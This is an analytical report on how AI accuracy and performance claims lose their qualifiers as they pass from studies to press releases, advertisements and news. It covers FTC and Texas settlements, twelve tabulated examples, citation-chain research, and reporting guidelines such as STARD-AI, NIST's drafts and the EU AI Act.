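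For the accuracy claims, the FTC relied on tests by NIST. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. By December 2023, none ranked in the top 100 for false non-match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that the software wrongly rejects. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. But a rank doesn't show how many errors the software made, and when many algorithms are ranked, the difference in error rates between 10th and 110th place could be small.

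NIST's results also showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, which is not unusual. According to the complaint, NIST has found that many algorithms produce more false matches for women than for men, and more for African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones. The problem was that IntelliVision had advertised zero bias without tests to support the claim.

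Whether unequal error rates amount to "bias" is disputed. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the case but declined to settle the definition. He wrote that bias might also mean that the developers intended to discriminate or took too little care to avoid differences. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal rates of false matches and false non-matches. "Accurate" is similarly ambiguous, so by Ferguson's reasoning, a company that advertises "90% accurate" without naming the metric might need evidence for each metric that a reasonable customer could have in mind.

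The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The terms appear in *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). For 20 years, the company must have competent testing to support any claim about accuracy or lack of bias. Its test records must list the number of images, the number of different people in them, and any technique used to modify the images. It must also keep any information that contradicts its results.

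### Fewer than one "severe hallucination" in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. According to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, it advertised an error rate or "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". In 2024 Paxton announced a settlement after an investigation found that such metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

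Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The company based the rate on a system that classifies errors by severity, and pointed out that the industry has no standard system for hospital summaries. It also complained that Paxton had raised the safety of its products in his press release, although the agreement doesn't mention it.

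Without a standard, it's hard to say who was right. One reviewer could call a missing allergy a severe error and another could call it moderate, and only severe errors count towards the advertised rate. "Per 100,000" also needs a unit. If Pieces was counting sentences and each summary has 20, one severe error in 100,000 sentences would be one in 5,000 summaries.

Establishing such a low rate also requires checking many outputs. If errors are independent, a company would have to check roughly 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors before it could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below one in 100,000. If it checked 1,000 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 330. Reviewers who missed half of the severe errors would also make the rate look half as high as it is. The public accounts of the case don't include the number of outputs Pieces checked or a corrected rate.

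When Pieces advertises a metric, the settlement requires it to clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, but it doesn't have to use any particular metric. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used to train its products, what the products are for, and what limitations and risks it knows of. The agreement lasts five years and includes no fine. Pieces says the attorney general can cancel it after one year on request.

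A hospital with a definition and a method could use them to check a sample of its own summaries. But people can drop the word "severe" when they repeat the figure. The HIPAA Journal's article gives it as an error rate of less than one per 100,000, which would cover all mistakes, not just severe ones.

### What the settlements don't decide

No court ruled on any of these three cases. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Reports often present such allegations as established facts. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) uses "alleged" in its headline, but its text says the FTC "found" the accuracy to be 53%. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims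 by FTC* describes the claim about millions of faces as "found to be false". Texas Scorecard shortened Paxton's "likely inaccurate" to "inaccurate".

A court might have disagreed with the regulators about the evidence. In July 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the FTC in a case about the insulating power of a building material. Gordon (2021), in *FTC Put to the Test on Inadequate Testing Claims*, explains that the court rejected the agency's standard for reliable testing, and that courts are often more flexible than the FTC about such standards. They are even less settled for AI performance, where Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advised clients that standards of evidence were still developing.

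The agreements also bind only the companies and the people acting with them. If Workado breaks its order, each violation could cost it up to $53,088, by the FTC's 2025 figures. It must email everyone who subscribed to the detector, but it doesn't have to contact people who used the free version. A blogger with no connection to the company who copied the 98% into a list of the best AI detectors doesn't have to correct it.

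## What is lost at each step of the chain

In most of the claims, as with Workado's 98%, somebody kept the number but dropped a condition. The table compares twelve of the claims with the original measurements. The third column gives the earliest changed wording in the surviving documents, or a typical one if those are undated. The claim that Watson gives legal advice with 90% accuracy is not in the table because no measurement has turned up to compare it with.

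| Claim | What somebody measured | Changed wording | Who changed it | Qualifier lost | Correction or critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and lung cancer, 2013 | probably decisions on insurance requests | 90% of lung cancer treatment decisions right | Forbes or WellPoint's Nussbaum | task, human baseline | Forbes probably revised its article |
| Watson for Oncology, 2016 | agreement with a tumour board | "accurately matches" doctors' advice | Healthcare IT News headline | metric | Coiera, 2018 |
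| Facebook and faces, 2016 | 97.35% on pairs of photographs (people 97.53%) | better than humans | Gollub or a conference speaker | benchmark, human score | none found |
| 85% of AI projects, 2018 | nothing (a forecast about biased results) | "won't deliver", then "ultimately fail" | BMC's blog, then Pactera | forecast, type of error | a later book chapter |
| LawGeex, 2018 | F-measure on five NDAs | "everyday business contracts" | LawGeex | type of contract | Adams |
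| GPT-4 and the bar exam, 2023 | 298 points, 89th percentile in one February | top 10% of test takers | OpenAI | reference group | Martínez, 2023 |
| Legal research tools, 2024 | false or wrongly sourced answers | "fabricated citations" | a later research paper | metric | none found |
| Workado | 98.2% on research abstracts | 98.3% on any text | Workado | type of text | FTC order, 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, 2025 | human task length at 50% success | longest task a model can complete | Epoch AI's summary | success rate | METR, January 2026 |
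| MAI-DxO, 2025 | hard cases, generalists without references | "experienced physicians" | Microsoft's announcement | kind of doctor | new study, 2026 |
| 95% of pilots, 2025 | pilots with large, measurable profits | 95% "are failing" | Fortune headline | definition of success | none found |
| 19% slower, 2025 | 16 developers with early-2025 tools | the same figure as current | bloggers | date | METR, February 2026 |

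The table shows that the numbers themselves hardly changed. Workado added a tenth of a point, and OpenAI rounded the 89th percentile up to the top 10%. A fact-checker who compared only the numbers with each source would have passed most of these claims. All of the claims are well known, and many were included because somebody had already questioned them, so the table can't show how often figures change in general.

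### Six kinds of change

In Watson's case, the task changed twice, from insurance decisions to cancer treatment and then to diagnosis. The second change began before the *Wired* headline. On the day of the launch, *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially* (Fitzgerald, 2013) described one of the two products as helping to "diagnose and treat lung cancer". Three days later, Insurance Journal (2013) ran almost the same text but described the product as helping to "assess treatments for lung cancer", which is closer to the partners' announcement. Neither copy shows who changed the wording. Some accounts also merged the two products. Encyclopedia.pub describes Watson's first commercial use as "utilization management decisions in lung cancer treatment", which combines the insurer's project with the hospital's.

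Writers who replace a metric usually replace it with accuracy. Healthcare IT News reported agreement as accuracy, LawGeex did the same with the F-measure, and the FTC did so with sensitivity. Accuracy is the one metric most readers think they understand, so the change looks like a simplification. The exception in the table is a paper that described every kind of false answer from legal research tools as an invented citation.

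A human baseline can disappear or change. The generalists in Microsoft's study became "experienced physicians" in the company's announcement and "human doctors" in *Wired*. Somebody probably invented the Watson comparison by combining two unrelated figures.

Changes of denominator are easy to miss because the percentage stays the same. In different versions of the claim about failing AI pilots, 95% was a share of pilots, companies, businesses or dollars.

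Gartner's forecast became a result in only 16 months, long before anyone could have known whether it was right.

A summary that doesn't date a result can become misleading even if nobody changes its wording. A summary of METR's 19% result that was fair in July 2025 was misleading a year later.

### Who made the change

The seller of the product made the first change in four of the twelve cases (Workado, LawGeex, OpenAI and Microsoft). Companies that sell related services first changed Gartner's forecast. The first change came from press headlines in two cases, and the Watson figure may be a third. The rest came from Gollub or a speaker he heard, bloggers, a research group and an academic paper. Journalists also often made a later change.

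The wording of some of the studies made them easy to misread. Facebook's paper had "Closing the Gap" in its subtitle, METR's update used the phrase "a speedup of −18%", and the report on failing pilots left its denominator unclear.

### How citations made a hypothesis into a fact

Research on citation chains helps show whether these cases are typical. The best-known study, Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), examined a belief in neurology that a protein called β amyloid builds up in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them. Greenberg found 242 papers in PubMed that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them, and traced every chain the citations formed.

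Ten of the papers contained relevant experimental data. The four that supported the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six that weakened or refuted it received 6%. Three of the neglected papers had together examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Two others came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so researchers seem to have avoided the critical papers because of their results rather than who reported them.

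Greenberg also documented citations that changed the meaning of their sources. One study had found none of the protein in three of its five patients, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Over ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 citation chains. Other papers had proposed that the protein appears before other signs of the disease. One included the statement that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that they come first. Of the 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing.

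Gartner's forecast went through the same change from hypothesis to fact. But the main distortion in Greenberg's network was that researchers ignored existing contrary evidence, whereas most of the AI claims spread before anyone had published a critique. The bar exam claim is closer to Greenberg's pattern, since some researchers kept citing the 90% figure after Martínez's critique.

Greenberg studied only one claim, and he did most of the classification himself, with a colleague checking 17% of the papers. He measured how a belief spread and did not test whether it was true. But others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 follow-up studies of a lung operation, in which an article questioning the operation received only two citations.

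### Exaggeration in the press release

The sellers in the table often changed a claim before any journalist saw it, and universities do this too. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration beyond the paper: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from studies that found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. The last column is calculated from the two columns before the odds ratio column.

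| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't | Odds ratio | Ratio of the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 | 4.5 |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 | about 9 |

The odds ratios could easily become viral claims themselves. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims, the odds of exaggerated news are 0.81/0.19, or 4.3, after an exaggerated press release and 0.18/0.82, or 0.22, after any other, so the odds ratio is about 20. A reporter would be wrong to write that exaggerated press releases make exaggerated news "20 times more likely", because 81% is only 4.5 times 18%.

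Going by the number of stories in each group, roughly 70% of the news stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a press release that already contained one. Journalists apparently added the exaggeration in the other 30%. Sumner's team stress that their study is observational, and a paper whose wording invites exaggeration might mislead a press officer and a journalist separately. The team also treated each paper as the standard, so they missed any exaggeration that was already in it.

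Exaggeration didn't seem to get the universities much more news coverage. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates of exaggeration may have changed since 2011. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported fewer exaggerated causal claims after this research appeared.

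The Watson launch doesn't fit the pattern, because Nussbaum apparently gave the percentages in person and the press release didn't contain them. A study of press releases would miss statistics shared this way.

### Conditions missing from the abstract

Many people read only a paper's abstract, so they may miss qualifiers that appear only in the full text. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. Researchers described AI as at least comparable to clinicians in 61 of the abstracts, and as superior in 23 of those. None of the 23 mentioned the need for further trials that follow new patients. Only nine of the 81 studies had followed new patients, and six had tested the system in a working clinic. The typical comparison group had four experts.

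The condition was also unusually common in the test sets. In studies with a yes-or-no answer, it was present in a median of 44% of test cases. At that rate, 88% of alarms from System A, the invented "90% accurate" test, would be correct, compared with 32% at the original rate of 5%.

Nagendran's team found two published randomised trials. A system for diagnosing cataracts in children had been 98% accurate in an earlier study but was 87% accurate in the trial, where senior consultants reached 99%. In the other trial, doctors performing colonoscopies found a type of precancerous growth in 29% of patients with AI and 20% without it. A strong early result may therefore shrink in practice, but AI can also help real patients. The review covers research up to June 2019, so it describes how researchers reported results then, not what medical AI can do now.

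A newer review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), used AI to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. That figure combines systems from four years, so it is not a score for any one model, and it depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how well trained the humans were. Humans did not necessarily win the other 67%, because some of those comparisons may have been draws.

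A written test can show whether doctors or a language model do better with written information, provided nobody describes it as a test of all medical work. Some critics reject such comparisons altogether. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls their conclusions "scientifically invalid" because doctors have to work from written case summaries, which suit a language model better. This objection goes too far, but it is a good reason to state the test conditions.

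In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test. In their invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without tools or web search and write that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis", which a newspaper then reports as a failure of AI.

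Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median gap was 10.5 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate many of the test dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the gap was 3.5 points. The lag appears in both calculations, but its size is uncertain. They didn't repeat the tests with better models, so the lag doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong.

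### Language models as links in the chain

People often ask a chatbot to summarise a paper, which adds another step where qualifiers can be lost. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted three kinds of broadening: leaving out how many people or things a result applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

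In one example, researchers found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 omitted the dose, the period and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts did.

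| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. In a separate comparison on 100 full articles, ChatGPT and DeepSeek summaries contained broad conclusions more often than summaries by medical experts (odds ratio 4.85). Those experts were writing for other doctors, so a university press office might have done no better than the chatbots.

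A broad conclusion can be true. "Aspirin thins the blood" is true, even though it is in the present tense and gives no number of patients. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original text but did not judge whether the evidence supported them. The newest models in their study date from March 2025, and no similar test of late-2026 models has turned up.

The paper also contains an example of the problem it studies. Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions. The 39 is an odds ratio. Since 20% of the medical abstracts had such conclusions, 39 times as many would be 780%, which is impossible. The counts in the table show that the summaries were about 4.5 times as likely to have them. The odds ratio may be calculated correctly, but Peters and Chin-Yee describe it as if it were a ratio of probabilities.

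Studies from 2026 suggest that models also interpret claims as stronger or broader than they should. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model can rate a paper's main result as stronger when it reads the abstract than when it reads the discussion. That study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how the public, scientists and models interpret unquantified claims, warns that chatbots may produce summaries broader than the original researchers would accept. It also says a broad interpretation can be reasonable, as when DeepSeek-V3.1 pointed to other research that supported a claim.

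### A qualifier's chances after five retellings

Suppose that everyone who retells a claim keeps a particular qualifier with probability 0.8. If each decision is independent and nobody restores a lost qualifier, the chance that it survives n retellings is 0.8ⁿ. For five retellings, that is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Even if people are fairly careful and each keeps a given qualifier 80% of the time, about two out of three chains of five retellings will lose it. Most figures also need more than one qualifier. If a figure has five and people drop them independently, the chance that all five survive is 33% after one retelling and 0.4% after five retellings.

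The 0.8 is invented, but it roughly fits the causal claims studied by Sumner's team. At 0.8 per retelling, 64% of claims would keep a qualifier through two retellings, from paper to press release and from press release to news. In the study, 39% of news stories made a stronger causal claim than the paper, so 61% did not.

The chance of losing a qualifier varies a great deal. Most people who copied Gollub's list word for word kept the note that Watson's legal advice covered only basic matters, but a headline writer with room for ten words has to drop almost everything. Lost qualifiers also sometimes return. Insurance Journal's version referred to treatment where the earlier story had referred to diagnosis, and 19% of the news stories that followed a press release with an exaggerated causal claim did not repeat the exaggeration.

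Independence is the least realistic assumption. In Greenberg's network, 63% of citation chains ran through a single review article, and 95% ran through at least one of four reviews by the same research group. If those reviews left out a qualifier, nearly everyone who relied on them missed it.

Suppose 100 bloggers each write about a claim at the end of a five-step chain, and each step has a 20% chance of dropping the qualifier. If the chains are entirely separate, about 33 posts will include the qualifier. If all the chains begin with the same press release, there is a 20% chance that its writer drops the qualifier and none of the posts include it. Otherwise, about 41 will. The average is still 33, but a reader who finds the same unqualified figure on 100 sites may be seeing the result of a single mistake.

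## Which reporting rules would have prevented the changes

If a press release drops a qualifier, most people who rely on the release won't see that qualifier, so the start of a citation chain seems the best place for a rule. Since 2024, several groups have published rules for reporting AI performance. Nearly all are voluntary, and most cover research papers or the reports that developers publish with new models. They would have prevented few of the changes to the best-known figures, because most of those changes happened in headlines, blog posts, advertisements or talks.

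### What the rules require

STARD-AI is the main guideline for studies of AI as a diagnostic test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that such a study should report, building on a 2015 guideline for diagnostic tests in general. Researchers fill in a form to show where their paper covers each item. The items on one completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, include the test's intended use, how it would fit into a clinic's workflow, and at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract.

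That measure can be sensitivity, specificity or another metric, so a paper on the prostate cancer test with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity could meet the item about the title or abstract by reporting only the 98%. A separate checklist, STARD for Abstracts, covers the rest of the abstract.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories, with example answers that show developers what good reporting looks like. Its first version covers only tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though its questions about the human baseline would suit almost any comparison with people. In 2025, Wei and colleagues proposed a checklist for human baselines in AI evaluations generally.

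Other rules concern statistics. Miller asks for standard errors and, in his worked example, reports the difference between two models as well as their separate scores. In February 2026 NIST added a more elaborate method that also estimates how hard each question is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

NIST's broader guidance, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version has turned up, and the guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July still links to the draft. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and "qualified claims" that don't extend a result beyond what the benchmark was meant to test. The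 network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, asks NIST to be more specific. A system with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone, so the comment recommends that evaluators state which use a claim is about. It also warns against treating a single run as proof that a system is reliable, because the same system often gets different results when it repeats a task.

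*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), has a much shorter list of minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. With a range that wide, another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

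A developer could follow some of these documents and still publish a bare score. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), includes a general template for describing a model. The only required field identifies the model. The fields for intended use and test results are optional, although the template allows an industry to make them compulsory for its members.

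### Europe's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will be binding. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose and any known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A provider could no longer write "90% accurate" without naming the metric.

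The Act doesn't prescribe one metric for everyone. The maker of System A, the invented test whose alarms are right just 32% of the time, might try to declare only its 90% sensitivity. A regulator could object that the share of correct alarms is also relevant, but nobody can tell yet how strictly regulators will read the rule.

These duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and both articles are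 in section 2.

Even then, the duties will cover only some of the products in this history. Software that searches a gallery of faces for a suspect is generally high-risk, but software that only checks whether a phone's user is its owner is not. A legal research tool meant for judges can be high-risk, while the same tool sold to law firms usually isn't. Workado sold its detector to marketers, so the duties would probably not have covered it, though they might cover a detector meant to catch students cheating in exams.

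The declaration also goes into the instructions, which are mainly for the organisations that use the system. An executive could still give a different number on stage.

### The rules against twelve changes

The table lists the twelve changes compared in the previous section. Its last column gives a judgement of what would have happened if the rules had existed at the time and everyone they cover had followed them.

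| Claim | Where the change appeared | Closest rule | Would it have stopped the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and lung cancer | press event or *Forbes* | none | no |
| Watson for Oncology "accurately matches" doctors | news headline | name the metric | no, the study had named it |
| Facebook's software beats humans at faces | talk or social media post | describe the human baseline | no, the paper gave both scores |
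| 85% of AI projects fail | company blog | none, since nobody had measured anything | no |
| LawGeex and "everyday business contracts" | press release | qualified claims | yes, if it covered press releases |
| GPT-4 in the top 10% | model report | describe the human baseline | probably |
| Legal tools' "fabricated citations" | a later research paper | define the metric | no, the study had defined it |
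| Workado's 98.3% | advertisement | match the test to the use | yes, if it covered advertisements |
| METR's "longest task" | another group's summary | define the metric | no, METR had defined it |
| MAI-DxO and "experienced physicians" | company announcement | describe the human baseline | yes, if it covered announcements |
| 95% of pilots fail | news headline | none written for business surveys | no |
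| AI makes programmers 19% slower | blogs | date the test | no, the trial gave its dates |

Of the twelve claims, only the bar exam claim first changed in the kind of document that most of these rules cover, OpenAI's own technical report, which said "top 10% of test takers". A rule on human baselines would have made OpenAI name the comparison group, and "top 10% of February candidates in Illinois" would have led readers to ask about July candidates. STREAM itself wouldn't have applied, because the bar exam doesn't test knowledge of chemical or biological weapons.

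Three more changes came from companies describing their own products, so the rules would have prevented them only if the rules also covered marketing. Workado, for example, made its claim even though the students who built the model had already published its poor results.

The rules would not have prevented the other eight changes. In five of them, the original researchers had reported the qualifier that somebody later dropped. The other three involve the Watson remark, the Gartner forecast and the report on failing pilots, and none of the rules was written for sources like these. Samuel Nussbaum's percentages for Watson, for example, did not come with a paper, model report or instruction manual to which a rule could apply.

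Miller's rule wouldn't have prevented any of the twelve changes, because none of them resulted from a missing margin of error. It would have helped with other claims, such as Watson's best result in Bangalore. Readers who saw "96%, from 112 patients" would have known to be careful with it.

### How far researchers follow the rules

Reporting rules also work only if researchers follow them. The review *AI in Healthcare* cites findings that only a fraction of published medical AI studies fully follow reporting guidelines, and suggests that this may be partly because there is no universal, high-quality guideline. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) are more hopeful in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, citing evidence that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

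Reporting is no better for general AI benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they collected lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the run. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items on their list. They wrote that list themselves, so developers hadn't promised to follow it, and software that collects documentation can miss some of it. Even so, a reader checking a score would usually have had to ask the developer for details.

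In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 47 of the 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only one gave the resolution of the screens that people used. Reports gave time limits just as rarely.

No good evidence has turned up on whether developers follow STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three reports on leading models, but developers published all three before the standard existed. The comparison is a useful baseline for measuring later progress.

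### Do caveats survive quotation?

The main objection to all these rules is that they lengthen the report without changing the sentence that people quote. A developer can add two pages of limitations, and a journalist will still take the number from the first paragraph. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long documents can overwhelm readers and suggest separate versions for different audiences, but this only helps people who read at least one of them.

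It would be better to put the qualifiers in the sentence people will quote. The best test of this idea comes from health news. In *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders sent researchers 312 press releases before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups and suggested changes, which the press office could accept, edit or reject.

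In one group, the team suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. An experiment could support "drinking wine increases cancer risk", but a study that had only found a correlation got "may increase" or "is linked to". In another, the team added a separate statement, for example that the study was observational and couldn't show that wine had caused the cancer. A third group got both changes. The fourth got a harmless change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage".

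The team then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases. In the table, the first two columns of figures compare the researchers' randomly assigned groups, and the last two sort the releases by what they contained when the press office sent them out.

| What the news story had | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Release had it | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
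| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the small difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the releases that got both changes. This is weak support for the suggestions, but the test was also weak, because press officers rejected about 40% of the suggested changes to main claims and 59% of those to headlines, and many had already become more careful on their own. Fewer than 10% of the offices' releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015 included an explicit caveat about cause and effect, compared with over 30% of the drafts in the trial before the researchers suggested anything. In the issued releases, the main claims matched the evidence 91% of the time in the groups with suggested wording and 82% of the time in the others.

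The differences are much larger in the last two columns, but that comparison isn't randomised. Careful press offices may work with careful scientists, whose results attract careful reporters. This explanation is less convincing for the separate statements. News stories almost never included one unless the press release did, so journalists very probably took them from the release.

Adams and colleagues found no evidence that cautious releases get less coverage, as press officers might worry. In the randomised groups, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the team had suggested more accurate claims. When the team suggested adding a statement, 53% made the news, compared with 56% when it didn't, so a small loss is possible. When the researchers grouped releases by what they contained, 66% of those with a statement made the news, compared with 52% of those without one, which surprised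 them.

The results support putting the caution in the main claim rather than in a separate caveat. When a release about an observational study had a cautious main claim, 64% of the news stories did too. When a release had a separate caveat, only 20% of the stories had one. If a second writer worked from the news story and kept each at the same rate, 41% of the retellings would have the cautious claim and 4% would have the separate caveat. The real gap is probably smaller, because 34% of news stories made a cautious claim even when the release hadn't.

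AI claims are harder to protect from distortion. The trial mostly tested whether a journalist would keep a word such as "may", while a journalist reporting a performance figure would have to include the test set, the metric and a description of the people in the comparison. The press offices had also agreed to take part and weren't selling anything. A company may not want a more modest claim to spread, even if it gets just as much coverage.

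The evidence from the AI cases is mixed. Most copies of Gollub's list kept the few words limiting Watson's legal advice to basic matters. But "around" disappeared from "around the top 10%" within OpenAI's own report. METR put details about the developers in its graph's title, and bloggers still presented the 19% as current.

### Microsoft's claim in one sentence

A version of Microsoft's "four times" claim about MAI-DxO that stays true when somebody quotes it alone could be:

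"In 2025, Microsoft's AI correctly diagnosed 84% of 56 hard written cases; generalist doctors without references averaged 20%."

The sentence has 18 words. It gives two scores instead of a multiple, and both scores come from the same 56 cases, unlike those in Microsoft's announcement. The denominator is right after the first percentage, where it is awkward to cut. For the same reason, "hard" and "written" are next to "cases", and "generalist" is right before "doctors".

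The sentence still leaves out the margin of error and the fact that the doctors had no colleagues to ask. The most important omission is that the test included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A writer with room for a second sentence should use it to say this. If one sentence included everything, people would probably shorten it, and they might cut the wrong part.

A headline has less space but can keep most of the qualifiers, as in "AI beats generalists working from memory on hard written cases". At ten words, it is about as long as *Wired*'s headline about human doctors. It leaves out the size of the gap, which does less harm than leaving out the kind of doctor.

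Someone writing in late 2026 should use the newer study, in which some doctors could look things up: "In a 2026 study, Microsoft's AI correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases; doctors with references got 36%." This comparison is better, and the AI's lead is still large. Companies with strong products therefore don't always lose much by stating the test conditions. Stating them does the most harm to a company whose advantage disappears once readers know how it ran the test.

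### Links, dates and corrections

People who repeated a figure made many of the changes, but most of these rules don't apply to them. Three habits would have prevented much of the damage.

One rule is to open the primary source, confirm that it contains the number, and link to it. The BMC post on failing AI projects cited only news articles, but opening Gartner's own release would have revealed a prediction about biased results. Checking is necessary because a linked document may not contain the number, as with the irrigation figures. The link should also lead to the exact result. Reuel and colleagues trace each score down to the metric, which is more than a newspaper needs but would suit a database.

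Telling readers when a figure has no primary source is the only one of the proposals that could have caught Nussbaum's remark. A reporter at the Watson launch could have asked, "90% of what?" If nobody could answer, the reporter could have left the figure out or written that WellPoint gave no source for it. Telecare Aware and *Wired* would then have had much less to repeat.

Writers should also give the date of the test, which may be much earlier than the date of the article. Adding "in early 2025" to the 19% slowdown would have kept the claim accurate when it was quoted later. For documents that change after release, Amironesei and Dunietz want the date of the last update to be clearly visible. This would also help on any web page with a running list of AI statistics.

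Corrections are the hardest part, because the person who fixes a figure rarely knows who has copied it. Reposts of what was probably the earlier *Forbes* article about Watson stayed online. A visible note giving the old claim, the new one and the date would at least have shown later readers that the claim had changed. Reuel and colleagues include a field in their records for marking a model or benchmark as out of date or replaced, but filling it in is voluntary.

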